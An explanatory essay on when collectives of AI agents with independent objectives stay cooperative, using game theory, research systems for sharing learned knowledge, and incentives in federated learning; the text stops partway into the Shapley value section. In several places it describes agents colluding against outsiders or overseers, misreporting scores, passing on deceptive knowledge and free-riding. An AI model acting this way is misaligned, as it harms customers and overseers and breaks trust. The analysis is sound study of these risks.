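# Stability of cooperation among AI agents that keep their own objectives while joining a shared collective

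## The question and the concepts it needs

An AI agent is a program that works towards a goal over many steps and chooses its own actions. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. Agents that share an environment and respond to one another form a multi-agent system. Such systems were still rare when *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, examined their dangers, but groups of agents were already trading assets worth millions of dollars and recommending actions to military commanders.

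A collective is a group of agents that exchange knowledge or resources and gain from the exchange, whether or not they share a goal. Often a single principal deploys the whole group and gives every agent the same goal. Some researchers instead propose collectives in which each agent keeps an independent objective, meaning a goal or reward that does not depend on how the others score. One example is a 2024 proposal for a collective of independent learning agents.

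Agents benefit from pooling knowledge because it is hard to find and easy to copy. Suppose four companies each run an agent that repairs software. If one agent spends a day tracing a fault, the other three can use the result in seconds. But writing up the finding takes the first agent time and may give a competitor an advantage. An agent that reads the others' findings without sharing its own gets the benefit without the work, which economists call free-riding. If all four do this, the pool is empty. As Hammond and colleagues observe, information is a strategic asset, so any selfish actor has reason to guard what it knows. The question is whether a collective of agents with separate goals can hold together despite free-riding, without its members turning on each other or on outsiders, and without losing sight of the group's purpose.

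### Four conditions of stability

A collective is stable when four things are true of it.

1. No member gains by leaving. An agent that would do as well alone has no reason to stay. When this condition fails the group empties, and the agents with most to contribute are likely to go first, since they learn least from the rest.
2. No member gains by withholding its contribution. When this one fails, everybody stays and the pool dries up, or it fills with worthless entries that satisfy the rules on paper.
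3. No subgroup gains by colluding against the rest or against outsiders. Two agents might pass their best findings to each other and scraps to everyone else. Or the whole group might work together smoothly at the expense of customers, or of the people who oversee it.
4. The group's aims stay those its founders gave it. Failure here is drift: a gradual change in what the group pursues. It can happen while every member goes on contributing.

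A group can meet some of these conditions while badly failing another. A well-run cartel, for example, loses no members and punishes any that break its rules. But it fails by colluding, and it harms its customers more when its members are better disciplined.

### Common goals and separate ones

Hammond and colleagues say agents have a common interest only when they have identical preferences over outcomes, like teammates who win or lose together. By this definition, two agents that both want a prize only one can win do not have a common goal. At the opposite extreme from common interest, one agent's gain is exactly another's loss. Nearly all settings of practical interest lie between these extremes. Game theorists call them mixed-motive settings, where agents can gain by working together and also by taking advantage of one another.

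Identical goals make cooperation easier but don't guarantee it. Hammond and colleagues trained two copies of GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI language model, to give way to emergency vehicles. One learned the American convention of pulling to the right, and the other learned an Indian convention of pulling to the left. The specialised models failed in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, while models without the special training failed in 2 of 40. One agent could have solved the problem by announcing which way it would pull, since the other would have had no reason to doubt it. Announcements are less reliable when agents have independent objectives, because an agent may gain by announcing one thing and doing another. Hammond and colleagues expect better communication to reduce failures among agents with a shared goal, but they warn that more capable agents may produce worse outcomes when goals differ.

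### Social dilemmas and public goods

A pool that depends on voluntary contributions is a social dilemma, a situation in which each agent does best by not cooperating, yet all do worse if none cooperates. The two-player version is the prisoner's dilemma. In larger groups it commonly appears as the free-rider problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* lists three features of this problem: each member's benefit depends mainly on what the others contribute, a member gives up more by contributing than its own contribution brings back, and one member's decision has little effect on how much the others give. David Hume observed in 1740 that cooperation is harder in large groups. Two neighbours can agree to drain a shared meadow because each knows the project will fail if he doesn't take part, but among a thousand, each "seeks a pretext to free himself of the trouble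 and expense".

Agents in a collective often pool a public good. Definitions vary, but the usual examples, such as street lighting, share two features. One person's use leaves no less for anyone else, and nobody can exclude non-payers at reasonable cost. A shared finding has the first feature because copying it doesn't use it up. Whether outsiders can be kept from reading it depends on how the designers build the store. A log open to any agent is fully a public good, while a library open only to members is what economists call a club good, like a theatre performance. This choice directly affects whether agents stay, because an agent that can keep reading after it leaves gains little from membership.

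### Four agents and a finding

Take four agents, each able to share one finding per round. Sharing costs the sharer 2 and gives each of the other three 1. Every shared finding therefore adds 1 to the group's total, though its source is out of pocket. One agent's payoff for the round looks like this:

| How many of the other three share | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent shares | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
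| The agent withholds | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

If all four share, each nets 1. If none does, each gets 0. A lone withholder collects 3 while the three sharers break even.

Withholding gives an agent 2 more than sharing in every column, so in a single round it is the best choice whatever the others do. The game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no single agent gains by changing its own, is for all four agents to withhold. This leaves every agent worse off than if all had shared. When everyone shares, no agent or group gains by leaving. An agent on its own gets 0, three agents that share only among themselves also get 0 each, and a pair that does so loses 1 each.

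Now let the same four meet round after round, which game theorists call a repeated game. Write d for the weight an agent puts on the next round relative to this one. If d is 0.9, a payoff of 1 next round counts as 0.9 today; d can equally stand for the chance that there will be a next round at all. Suppose every agent shares until someone withholds, after which nobody ever shares again. An agent that keeps sharing collects 1 per round for ever, worth 1 + d + d² + …, or 1/(1−d). An agent that withholds collects 3 at once and nothing afterwards. Sharing is stable when

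1/(1−d) ≥ 3, that is, when d ≥ 2/3.

The agents are as selfish as before, but retaliation has removed one part of the free-rider problem, because each agent's choice now determines whether the others keep contributing. The threat to stop sharing is also credible. Once sharing has stopped, an agent that resumed it alone would lose 2 a round, so each agent does best by carrying out the threat.

If retaliation is gentler, agents must be more patient for it to deter withholding. An agent that withholds gains 2 immediately and gives up 1 in each round of punishment, so two rounds can never deter an agent that discounts the future at all. Three rounds are enough only if d is about 0.81 or higher.

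So far the others always notice. Let them notice withholding only with probability q, and let an undetected withholder carry on as a member in good standing. It then gets 3 now, plus a chance of 1−q that sharing survives into the next round. Sharing holds if

1/(1−d) ≥ 3 + d(1−q)/(1−d), that is, if q ≥ 2(1−d)/d.

Patient agents need rather little monitoring. When d is 0.9, the group has to catch only about 22% of cases of withholding. When d is 0.8 it must catch half of them, and when d is 2/3 it must catch them all.

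The agents do need accurate monitoring, because the formula doesn't account for false alarms. If an honest agent appears to be withholding in one round out of a hundred, permanent retaliation ends the sharing after a hundred rounds on average, even though nobody withheld anything. Sharing survives such mistakes better under limited punishments, but these require the additional patience already described.

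Increasing the group's size can make sharing easier or harder to sustain. If costs stay the same and detection is perfect, sharing among n agents requires a d of only 2/(n−1), which is 0.2 for eleven agents, because each agent has more to lose when the pool is bigger. But a larger group can also lower q, as Hume worried, because one silent member among thousands is hard to spot.

Cooperation that depends on the threat of retaliation breaks down if the agents know which round is last. Agents do better by withholding in that round because nobody can retaliate afterward. Nothing they do in the second-to-last round can then affect the last, so they do better by withholding there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This argument doesn't work if nobody knows when the game ends, because it requires a known final round.

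Language models behave roughly as the retaliation argument requires. Singh (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, entered models in a repeated prisoner's dilemma tournament against 240 established strategies and found that they start out cooperative, retaliate when exploited, and forgive. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), average cooperation stayed between 89 and 95 per cent through round fifteen. The researchers first compared this with the theory for games of known length, then corrected themselves because nobody had told the models when the game would end, and without that knowledge conditional cooperation can be an equilibrium. Neither result establishes that a model weighs the future in anything like the way d describes. Habits learned from human text could produce the same moves, and might not carry over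 to a setting with different stakes.

### The folk theorem and its awkward consequence

The four-agent result is one case of the folk theorem, so named because game theorists in the 1950s treated it as common wisdom before anyone had proved it. The theorem says that if players are patient enough and can see what the others do, almost any pattern of play can last, provided it gives each player at least what that player could secure with all the others working against it. Robert Aumann stated the theorem precisely and proved it in 1959 for players who care about their long-run average payoff. Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin extended it in 1986 to any finite number of players who discount the future, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005).

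In the example, an agent can always secure 0 by withholding, so sharing by all four can last, and so can sharing by none. An uneven arrangement can also last, in which three agents share every round and the fourth shares every other round. The fourth then averages 2 per round and the others 0.5 each, which is still more than the 0 they could secure by withholding. A stable collective can therefore include some free-riding. The theorem covers only which patterns can last. The pattern a group settles into depends on its history, its conventions and luck.

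The argument holds even when cooperation harms people outside the group. If the four agents are sellers, and sharing is replaced with keeping one's price high, which costs a seller 2 in lost sales and sends 1 to each rival, the table and the 2/3 threshold stay the same. The customers, who are not players, pay the higher prices. The Academy works through the textbook version, in which identical firms all charge the monopoly price until one undercuts, and then all sell at cost forever. With n firms, the cartel holds if d is at least 1−1/n, which is 0.5 for two firms, 0.75 for four and 0.9 for ten. Cartels become harder to sustain as they grow because the members divide a fixed profit, whereas a pool of findings grows with the number of contributors. The logic is otherwise the same, and the Academy notes that economists have used it to explain both merchant guilds and the mafia. A designer who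 gives agents longer memories or a longer future together makes both useful cooperation and collusion easier to sustain.

Aumann's 1959 work also dealt with cliques by defining a strong equilibrium, in which no group of players can change their strategies together so that all of them benefit. Some games have no such equilibrium. Where one exists, it protects members from a conspiracy within the group but does not protect outsiders, so the four colluding sellers would still count as being in a strong equilibrium.

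Limited visibility need not prevent AI agents from sustaining cooperation. *Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) models AI systems that each advise a large population of clients, who then play against one another. Each adviser sees the moves in its clients' games but not which system recommended them. The paper nevertheless proves a folk theorem for the advisers: any achievable payoffs that give each adviser more than it can guarantee itself can be sustained in an approximate equilibrium, where no adviser gains more than a tiny amount by deviating.

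Their model also complicates the idea of separate agents, since many agents that look independent may run on the same system. In one example, clients play a single-round prisoner's dilemma in which each gets −2 if both cooperate and −4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets −5. One system advises 90 per cent of clients and another advises the remaining 10 per cent. The large system's best policy is to recommend cooperation, because its clients mostly meet each other. The small system recommends defection, and its clients exploit the large system's cooperating clients. The small system's clients average −0.4, while the large system's average −2.3. The result assumes that clients follow the advice they are given, which is a safer assumption for software than for people.

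### Changing the rules

Agents can retaliate without any help, but a designer can also give them a mechanism, a set of rules for rewards, information or decisions under which self-interested agents produce a desired result. Leonid Hurwicz, who began the theory in 1960, described a mechanism as a game in which participants send messages to one another or to a centre and a fixed rule turns the messages into an outcome. The rules are incentive compatible if each participant does best by reporting truthfully. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2007* (2007) explains the revelation principle, by which a designer looking for the best mechanism need only search among those in which participants report directly and truthfully.

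One simple mechanism for the four agents is to open the pool only to contributors. A withholder then gets 0 instead of 3, and sharing by everyone is an equilibrium even in a single round. The bad equilibrium, in which nobody shares, remains because an agent that shares alone still loses 2. A fine of more than 2 for withholding removes it. If the enforcer catches only a fraction q of cases, the fine has to exceed 2/q, which is 9 when q is 2/9.

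Both rules depend on someone knowing whether an agent has shared and whether what it shared was any good, but often only the agent knows. The Academy illustrates this problem with the sale of a piano, where seller and buyer each know only their own valuation. If both valuations are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the best possible trading rule produces a sale only when the buyer's valuation exceeds the seller's by at least 0.25, so some deals that would benefit both never happen. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no mechanism with voluntary participation can capture all the gains in such a trade. Public goods are harder still, because providing them efficiently may require taxing users without unanimous consent, which is hard to reconcile with members being free to leave the collective. Economists have also proved limits on what any rule for dividing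 a team's joint output can achieve.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that enforcing cooperation with penalties replaces one free-rider problem with a more tolerable one, because the group now uses resources for monitoring and punishment that could have gone toward the shared good. The same entry describes another option, which is to change what the participants want. With people this means philosophy or shame, but developers can do it with AI agents by shaping their objectives in training. Hammond and colleagues doubt that this will help where private, self-interested companies build the agents independently. It also has a drawback specific to this kind of collective, because the members' objectives become less independent as their preferences converge.

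### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of multi-agent systems by what the agents' goals are and whether anyone wants them to cooperate. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate despite a common goal, as with the two driving models. Conflict is a failure to cooperate among agents whose goals differ. It includes any mixed-motive outcome in which one agent could be made better off without making another worse off, so four agents that all quietly withhold their contributions are in conflict even though none has attacked another. Collusion is unwanted cooperation, and the standard case is in competitive markets. When a collective loses its members or their contributions, the failure is usually conflict.

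Collusion is the hardest of these to recognise because from outside it can look like good teamwork. *Institutional AI* (2026), a study of language models in simulated markets, reports that the open problems Idowu and colleagues identify in preventing collusion include distinguishing harmful collusion from beneficial cooperation and working out which agent was responsible. The usual definition, secretive cooperation that harms others, is of limited help because simple pricing programs may have nothing one could call an intention, and agents built alike can act in step without exchanging messages.

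Hammond and colleagues identify seven risk factors behind the three failures: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, commitment and trust problems, emergent agency, and security weaknesses. Drift of aims is closest to emergent agency, in which a group acts as if it had a goal that none of its members has. For example, the goal of building a mound predicts what a termite colony does, even though no termite plans one. In their hypothetical AI example, moderation bots on a social network are each built to raise engagement or filter unwelcome posts, but together they shift the users' political views.

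Game theory helps least with this condition. Its calculations treat each player's payoffs as fixed, so no value of d or q can guarantee that a group will keep pursuing its original goals. In February 2025 Hammond and colleagues knew of no case of collective agency among advanced AI agents, but the events of 2026 have made that statement out of date.

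## The 2024 proposal for a collective of independent learning agents

*A collective AI via lifelong learning and sharing at the edge* (Soltoggio, Ben-Iwhiwhu et al., 2024) proposes a network of AI agents that keep learning for as long as they operate and share what they learn with one another. The "edge" refers to devices outside data centres where data are first collected, such as phones, cameras and robots. The article, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, reviews work from several fields and argues that such a network is becoming feasible.

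The idea grew out of Shared-Experience Lifelong Learning (ShELL), a programme that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) opened in June 2021. According to Nextgov's *DARPA Wants AI That Can Learn From Others’ Experiences* (2021), DARPA offered each project up to $1 million for a six-month feasibility study followed by a year of building a prototype. Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt engineer leads DARPA project to enable AI machines to gain, share* (2021) announced that one of the awards went to a Vanderbilt team working with Andrea Soltoggio of Loughborough University. Researchers from both universities built the two systems described below.

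ShELL agents start out identical and diverge because they work in different places. DARPA planned to reward each agent for its performance on its own tasks, so they have independent objectives. They also don't compete, since one agent's success takes nothing from another. In federated learning, by contrast, many devices usually help train a single shared model.

### What agents learn and what they share

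Developers usually train a model once and freeze it before release. If they later train it on a new task, it tends to lose what it learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Lifelong learning is a family of methods for learning one task after another without this loss. Some methods replay old examples. Others protect the parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that mattered for earlier tasks. A third group gives each task its own parameters, which also makes sharing easier because an agent can share what it learned about one task without sharing anything else.

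Soltoggio and colleagues compare several things that agents might send one another:

| What an agent sends | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Data, such as labelled images or records of actions and rewards | Works between agents with different models | Needs a lot of bandwidth and exposes private information |
| All of a model's parameters | Packs the lessons of a large dataset into less space | Generally works only between agents with the same model |
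| Part of a model, such as the parameters for one task | Small, and the recipient takes only what it needs | The two models must still be compatible |
| Symbols, such as words or code | Very compact | The agents need a common language first |

Agents can broadcast a finding as soon as they make it, or wait for another agent to ask. Broadcasting spreads findings fastest, but in a large network it may flood every agent with redundant material. Sharing on demand saves bandwidth, but an agent may miss something useful because it didn't know to ask. Soltoggio and colleagues treat this as an engineering choice, but it also affects how easily a group can catch free-riders. Neither option makes this easy, because when an agent doesn't broadcast or doesn't answer a request, the others can't tell whether it is withholding knowledge or has none to share. The chance that they notice withholding, q in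 the earlier calculation, is therefore low.

### The safety argument

Soltoggio and colleagues present the agents' independence as a safety feature. They argue that if one central model runs large systems, a single failure could be catastrophic. If many small agents do the work, one agent's mistake does less harm, and when an agent fails, its replacement can learn from the remaining agents. Agents that learn independently also hold more varied knowledge and solutions, which makes the group more robust. Sharing knowledge keeps the collective affordable because each agent needs less training of its own, whereas training GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, which few organisations can pay. They hope for "an efficient, diverse and resilient democracy of AI" that offsets a few large, centralised models. In a statement from Loughborough University, Soltoggio predicted that it would significantly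 reduce the risk of domination by such models.

This is a good argument about accidents, because knowledge held on many machines survives the loss of any one of them. It is weaker on diversity. An agent that can copy the best available solution has little reason to look for another, so sharing may make the agents more alike. Ge, Li and colleagues (2023) make this the aim in *Lightweight Learner for Shared Knowledge Lifelong Learning*, where agents share until every one of them can master every task. Separate objectives do not prevent collusion either, since the four price-fixing sellers each pursued only their own profit. Soltoggio and colleagues describe no procedure for the agents to make decisions together, so "democracy" here means little more than that no single agent is in charge.

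### The assumption of honest sharing

The proposal rests on the assumption, stated near its beginning, that agents share what they know without trying to deceive other agents or undermine their performance. Each agent otherwise looks after its own results. This assumption takes for granted the second condition of stability, that no member gains by withholding, and the part of the third condition that protects members from one another, but not the part that protects outsiders. The proposal does argue for the first condition, on the grounds that agents have a reason to stay if they learn faster together.

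Soltoggio and colleagues consider several risks. An agent could pass on false or deliberately misleading knowledge, and automatic sharing would spread it quickly. Unethical or illegal skills could spread before any human stepped in. Shutting down some agents might not help, because others would have copies of what was shared and couldn't easily unlearn it. Without central governance, it may also be unclear who is responsible when an agent learns a skill from the group and uses it for its own ends.

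Soltoggio and colleagues' remedies are to admit only trusted agents, to test knowledge before using it, and to check that it fits the recipient's own objectives. These all screen what an agent receives, so they do little about free-riding, in which an agent withholds its own knowledge while using what others share. Restricting membership would help if the group expelled agents for not contributing, but Soltoggio and colleagues propose it as a guard against deception. Testing could create a second free-rider problem, because checking a finding takes work that each agent would rather leave to another.

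The same defences also fail against collusion. A clique can keep its best findings to itself while still sending everyone else accurate knowledge. If the whole group profits at the expense of outsiders, having each agent check knowledge against its own objectives does not protect those outsiders. For example, a lesson on how to keep prices high would fit the objective of a seller's agent.

### Sharing through masks

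*Sharing Lifelong Reinforcement Learning Knowledge via Modulating Masks* (Nath, Peridis and colleagues, 2023) describes an early working system, L2D2-C. Its agents learn by trial and error from rewards. They all have the same neural network, whose connection strengths are set at random and never change. For each task, an agent learns a mask, a pattern that switches off some connections and leaves a smaller network that can do the task. Another agent can use the mask immediately because it has the same underlying network.

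When an agent starts a task, and at intervals afterwards, it sends the others the task's label and its current score. An agent replies if it has seen the task before and its score is at least 10 per cent higher. The first agent then requests the mask of the highest scorer.

On 16 simple navigation tasks, groups of agents had their largest advantage over a lone agent early in training, when a group of four scored roughly four times as much and a group of twelve roughly twelve times as much. The lead shrank as the lone agent slowly learned all the tasks. Sharing helped less when there were only three tasks to learn.

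Nath and colleagues also blocked queries at random to imitate lost connections. Even when this cut queries to a twentieth, the masks sent per agent fell only from about 28 to 16, because agents kept trying. Performance hardly suffered until communication stopped completely. A group that tolerates temporarily lost connections may still be vulnerable to free-riders, because they never answer queries.

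The experiment did include one deliberate free-rider. The researchers added an agent that requested masks from the others but never answered requests, so that they could measure the group's progress without disturbing it. The other agents answered its requests as they would any member's, and it had no effect on their learning. L2D2-C therefore has no defence against an agent that takes masks without sharing any.

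### How MOSAIC agents choose what to borrow

L2D2-C requires someone to label the tasks so that agents can identify when they are working on the same one. *Policy Search, Retrieval, and Composition via Task Similarity in Collaborative Agentic Systems* (Nath, Peridis and colleagues, 2025) removes this requirement with MOSAIC, a system whose agents identify for themselves which tasks resemble their own.

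Each agent takes 128 records of its experience, each listing a situation, an action and the reward that followed. It matches them to 50 reference points, the same for every agent, in the way that makes the total squared distance smallest. For each point it then adds up the matched records in proportion, which produces a long list of numbers describing the task. To compare its own list u with another agent's list v, it calculates the cosine of the angle between them:

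similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

This equals 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The agent requests masks only from agents whose similarity exceeds 0.5 and whose score is higher than its own. It then combines the borrowed masks with its own in a weighted sum. If its score is r, on a scale from 0 to 1, and it has received K masks, the starting weights are

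own mask: 0.5 + 0.5r  
each borrowed mask: 0.5(1 − r)/K

An agent that scores 0.2 and receives three masks gives its own mask a weight of 0.6 and each of the others about 0.13. Weak agents therefore rely more on the group, while strong ones rely mostly on themselves. Training then adjusts the weights to maximize reward.

Nath and colleagues gave each agent a different task and compared agents that shared with agents that learned alone:

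| Test | Number of tasks | Total reward with sharing | Total reward alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a path through a tree of images | 28 | 26.0 | 9.6 |
| Crossing a series of rooms (MiniHack) | 14 | 9.04 | 3.96 |
| Crossing a grid with obstacles (MiniGrid) | 14 | 11.67 | 10.78 |

In the deepest image trees, the chance of reaching the reward at random is about one in 130 million. Agents that shared failed on an average of 2 of the 28 tree tasks, compared with 18 for agents working alone. When agents chose without the similarity test, the total fell to 20.1. Without the test for a higher score, it still reached 25.6, but the agents took nearly twice as long to get halfway to the maximum.

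The benefits varied between settings and between agents. On MiniGrid, sharing raised the final total by only 8 per cent, so an agent there would lose little by leaving. In the image trees, agents with shallow trees could succeed alone, and agents with deeper trees built on their masks to solve tasks that no agent solved in isolation. The agents with shallow trees supplied knowledge that the others needed but had little to gain in return. If sharing had disadvantaged them at all, they would have been the first with a reason to stop.

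But any resources the agents used for sharing didn't count against their rewards, and helping another agent didn't hurt their own results. They also couldn't refuse, because the program made them answer requests and training changed only how they performed their tasks. The experiments are strong evidence that agents with separate tasks can gain from a shared pool, but they don't show whether self-interested agents would contribute to it. Nath and colleagues warn that if agents could learn when to communicate, some might exploit the group's knowledge without contributing, or share harmful policies.

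MOSAIC also does not verify the scores that agents report, so an agent could get a bad mask accepted by claiming a high score. Training would later tend to reduce the weight of a mask that earned no reward. This in effect tests the knowledge, as Soltoggio and colleagues recommend, but only after the receiving agent has started using it.

### Can a collective regulate itself?

Lai, Potter and colleagues (2024) argue in *Evolving AI Collectives Enhance Human Diversity and Enable Self-Regulation* that agents can develop cooperative norms without a designer imposing them. They study "free-formed collectives", whose members choose their own partners, topics and actions and have no assigned objectives. Ten copies of Claude 2.1, an old Anthropic language model, spent 30 rounds inviting one another to private conversations. Over time, they chose familiar partners more often and formed clusters.

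Some of them then played a public goods game in pairs. Each player starts with $100 and puts any part of it into a pot, which grows by 30 per cent before the two players split it equally. A dollar in the pot returns only 65 cents to the player who gave it, so a selfish player gives nothing. If both give everything, each ends with $130.

Agents with no shared history gave $72.50 on average. A pair from the collective that had often talked gave $87.80, and a pair that had never talked gave $97. Lai and colleagues next matched agents with a player that always gave nothing, and recorded how they treated their next partner. Agents with no history cut their contributions from $72.50 to $34, and their next partners then cut theirs from $80 to $27. In two chains of agents from the collective, contributions fell only from $100 to $79.75 in one and $86.75 in the other, and the next partners didn't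 cut theirs at all. Lai and colleagues conclude that social interaction can protect a group from the spread of bad behaviour, though cheating did spread through a later group of research agents at Google DeepMind.

The evidence for this is thin. All the agents in the collective came from one set of conversations, and the same agent began both chains. The most generous pair had never talked to each other, which counts against trust between partners as the explanation. Thirty rounds of friendly conversation may instead have made every agent more likely to continue in a friendly way, and Lai and colleagues found the conversations exclusively positive, even sycophantic. The models were also never told outright that players keep the money they hold back, so some may have misunderstood what they would earn by acting selfishly.

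Even if the effect is real, it could make free-riding more attractive. No agent punished or excluded the player that gave nothing. An agent that keeps all $100 gains $35 in that game. If its partner then cut later contributions by as much as these agents did, the free-rider would lose about $25 a game with a partner that had no history with the group, but only $9 to $13 with one from the collective. Forgiveness keeps one bad experience from reducing cooperation in the next game, but it also weakens the retaliation that makes sharing worthwhile for a selfish agent.

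Lai and colleagues warn that some collectives may never develop norms against malicious behaviour, and that betrayal by a trusted member could do more damage than an attack by an outsider. They add that a collective's values could come to conflict with human values, even if its members had learned to cooperate with each other.

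## Pooling data to train a shared model

Federated learning lets several participants train one model without handing over their data. A server sends everyone the current model. Each participant trains it on its own records and sends back the changes, known as a model update, and the server averages the updates into a new common model. After many rounds, every participant has a model trained on everyone's records. For instance, hospitals that each have a few scans of a rare condition can together train a model that helps them detect it sooner.

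The participants keep independent objectives. Each wants a model that works on its own cases, while doing as little computing and labelling and exposing as little private data as possible. Sharing did not reduce the rewards of MOSAIC's agents, but contributing here is a substantial burden, so a participant can gain by holding back. Drift of aims matters less, since the server sets at the start what the model should learn to predict.

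The shared model is a public good, since in the standard procedure every participant receives it whatever they contribute. Procaccia, Shao and Shapira (2025), in *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents*, warn that free-riding can eventually exhaust the pool of data. A server could make the model a club good instead by withholding it from some participants or sending them a worse version.

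### Two participants and one model

Suppose a model trained on m data points has an accuracy of 1 − 1/√m, and a participant's net benefit is its model's accuracy minus what it spends on data. Participant A pays 0.0005 per point and participant B pays 0.004. One more point adds about 1/(2m√m) to accuracy, so a participant working alone keeps collecting until that gain falls to its cost per point. A stops at 100 points and B at 25.

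| | Points from A | Points from B | A's net benefit | B's net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 100 | 25 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Sharing one model | 100 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Best combined total | 159 | 0 | 0.84 | 0.92 |

When A and B share a model, A still collects 100 data points. Another point would then add 0.0005 to accuracy, an eighth of what it would cost B to collect, so B collects none. B's net benefit rises from 0.70 to 0.90, while A gains nothing by joining.

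The number of points that is best for the pair is higher because each point helps both participants. Setting their combined gain from one more point equal to A's cost gives 2/(2m√m) = 0.0005, or about 159 points, all collected by A because it has the lower cost per point. A won't collect that many on its own, since it would lose about 0.009. B would gain about 0.021, so any payment from B to A between those amounts would leave both better off.

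Free-riding wastes little with two participants, but the waste grows with the group. If a hundred participants all had A's costs, they would still collect only 100 points between them, while the best total would be about 2,150.

A's position also threatens the first condition of stability, that no member gains by leaving, because A does better alone if joining has any downside. *Collaboration Equilibrium in Federated Learning* (2021) describes how a group can then break up. The participant with the most data learns nothing from the others and leaves. The one with the next most data could learn only from that participant, so it leaves too, and so on until nobody is collaborating.

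Participants may instead split into smaller groups. *Stable and Budget-Feasible Coalition Formation for Clustered Federated Learning* (2026) proves that, under certain rules for sharing gains between pairs of members, participants who move from group to group eventually reach an arrangement that nobody wants to leave. Even when payments stay within the budget, however, the paper finds no limit on how far total welfare under that arrangement can fall below the best possible.

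### Making accuracy depend on contribution

Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan (2022), in *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning*, prove a general version of the free-riding result. In their model, all participants draw data from the same source, each pays a fixed cost per data point, and each extra point adds less accuracy than the one before. The server announces its rule for sharing the trained model, and the participants then decide how much data to collect. If everyone gets the full model, only the participant with the lowest cost collects any data, and it collects only as much as it would have alone. If the task is too expensive for any participant alone, nobody collects data and no model is trained.

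Their remedy, accuracy shaping, gives each participant a model whose accuracy depends on how much data it contributes. A participant that contributes no more than it would have collected anyway receives a model trained only on its own data. Each data point beyond that amount raises its model's accuracy by slightly more than the point costs to collect, so the participant keeps collecting until it qualifies for the model trained on everyone's data. The server can weaken a model by training it on fewer points or adding noise, but in equilibrium it never has to, because every participant contributes enough to receive the full model.

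In the example, B's first 25 data points earn it an accuracy of 0.80, and each additional point adds just over 0.004. A's first 100 points earn it 0.90, and each additional point adds just over 0.0005. Both reach the full model, with an accuracy of 0.93, when A has contributed 167 points and B has contributed 58.

Free-riding has stopped, but the total of 225 points is well above the 159 that would be best for the pair. A's net benefit is still 0.85 and B's is back to 0.70, exactly what each had alone. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that this always happens under their rule, because it turns the whole gain from collaborating into more data. The extra data benefits the people who use the model, so the rule suits a regulator who wants safer driverless cars, which is their main example. But the members have almost no reason to prefer the group to working alone.

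Accuracy shaping can also make a group attempt a task that no member could afford alone, provided enough of them take part. But a participant gains nothing by being the only contributor, so it is still an equilibrium for nobody to contribute. The rule requires the server to know each participant's data costs. Karimireddy and colleagues show how to get participants to reveal these costs, but the server then gets less data than it otherwise could. They also assume that every data point is equally useful to everyone.

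### Participants with different data

*One for One, or All for All* (Blum, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2021) drops that last assumption. Each participant wants to contribute as little data as possible and still get a model that reaches a target accuracy on its own kind of data. A set of contributions is stable if no participant could contribute less and still reach its target. It is envy-free if no participant could swap contributions with someone who gives less and still reach its target.

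Envy-free contributions always exist, since everyone can contribute the same large amount. That may be wasteful, and most participants could then cut back and still meet their targets. Stable contributions exist when each participant's accuracy improves at no less than some minimum rate as it adds its own data, and at no more than some maximum rate as others add theirs.

A stable set of contributions may not exist when participants can only contribute whole samples. Blum and colleagues describe three participants in a circle, each of which reaches its target if either it or the one before it supplies a sample. One sample leaves one participant short, so at least two must contribute. But one of those two then comes directly after the other and can stop. That leaves the third participant short, and once it starts contributing, another can stop, so the cycle repeats indefinitely.

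Even when stable contributions exist, they can require many more samples than the group needs. Blum and colleagues construct a group of k participants in which one, the core, has data that overlap with everyone else's. The group needs the fewest samples when the core collects about √k, which serve everyone. But almost anyone's data satisfy the core's own target, so it has no reason to collect that many. In any stable arrangement, the others collect most of the samples and the total is about k. For a hundred participants, that is roughly ten times the minimum. Requiring envy-freeness increases the total by as much in this example.

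Stability in this sense doesn't rule out free-riding either. When each participant's benefit is a weighted sum of all the contributions, the stable arrangement that requires the least data in total may include members that contribute none. In that case, it also requires the least data of any possible arrangement for the members that do contribute.

Blum and colleagues also tested how much data a participant could hold back. Four participants trained a model to recognise handwritten characters, each aiming for 70 per cent accuracy on its own data. Under federated averaging, the standard method, a participant that used only a quarter of its data still had a 94 per cent chance of reaching the target by the tenth pass through the data. No participant working alone reached it with half of its data or less. A second method, which shifts the work towards participants that haven't yet met their targets,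 cut that chance to 45 per cent.

Procaccia and colleagues show that the gap between the stable arrangement that uses the fewest samples and the best arrangement overall can grow without limit. Suppose Alice's data are nearly all of one kind and Bob's nearly all of another, and both need a model that handles both kinds. If each supplies one sample, they will probably cover both kinds. If Bob supplies nothing and only one in fifty of Alice's samples is of his kind, she needs to supply about fifty. This too is an equilibrium, because Alice can't do any better unless Bob contributes.

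In their solution, the server calculates near-optimal contributions from what participants report about their data, then reimburses each participant in full. A participant has no reason to misreport, because it bears no cost and honest reports ensure that it gets an adequate model. They prove that, with two participants and a server using this kind of approximate plan, no other payment rule based only on contributions removes the incentive to misreport. Because the scheme doesn't generate the money for the reimbursements, they conclude that some outside money or cost sharing is unavoidable.

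### Paying by Shapley value

To pay participants for what they add, the server has to measure it. Many proposals use the Shapley value, a standard way of dividing the result of joint work. Each participant gets credit for how much the result improves when it joins, averaged over every possible order in which the participants could join one at a time.

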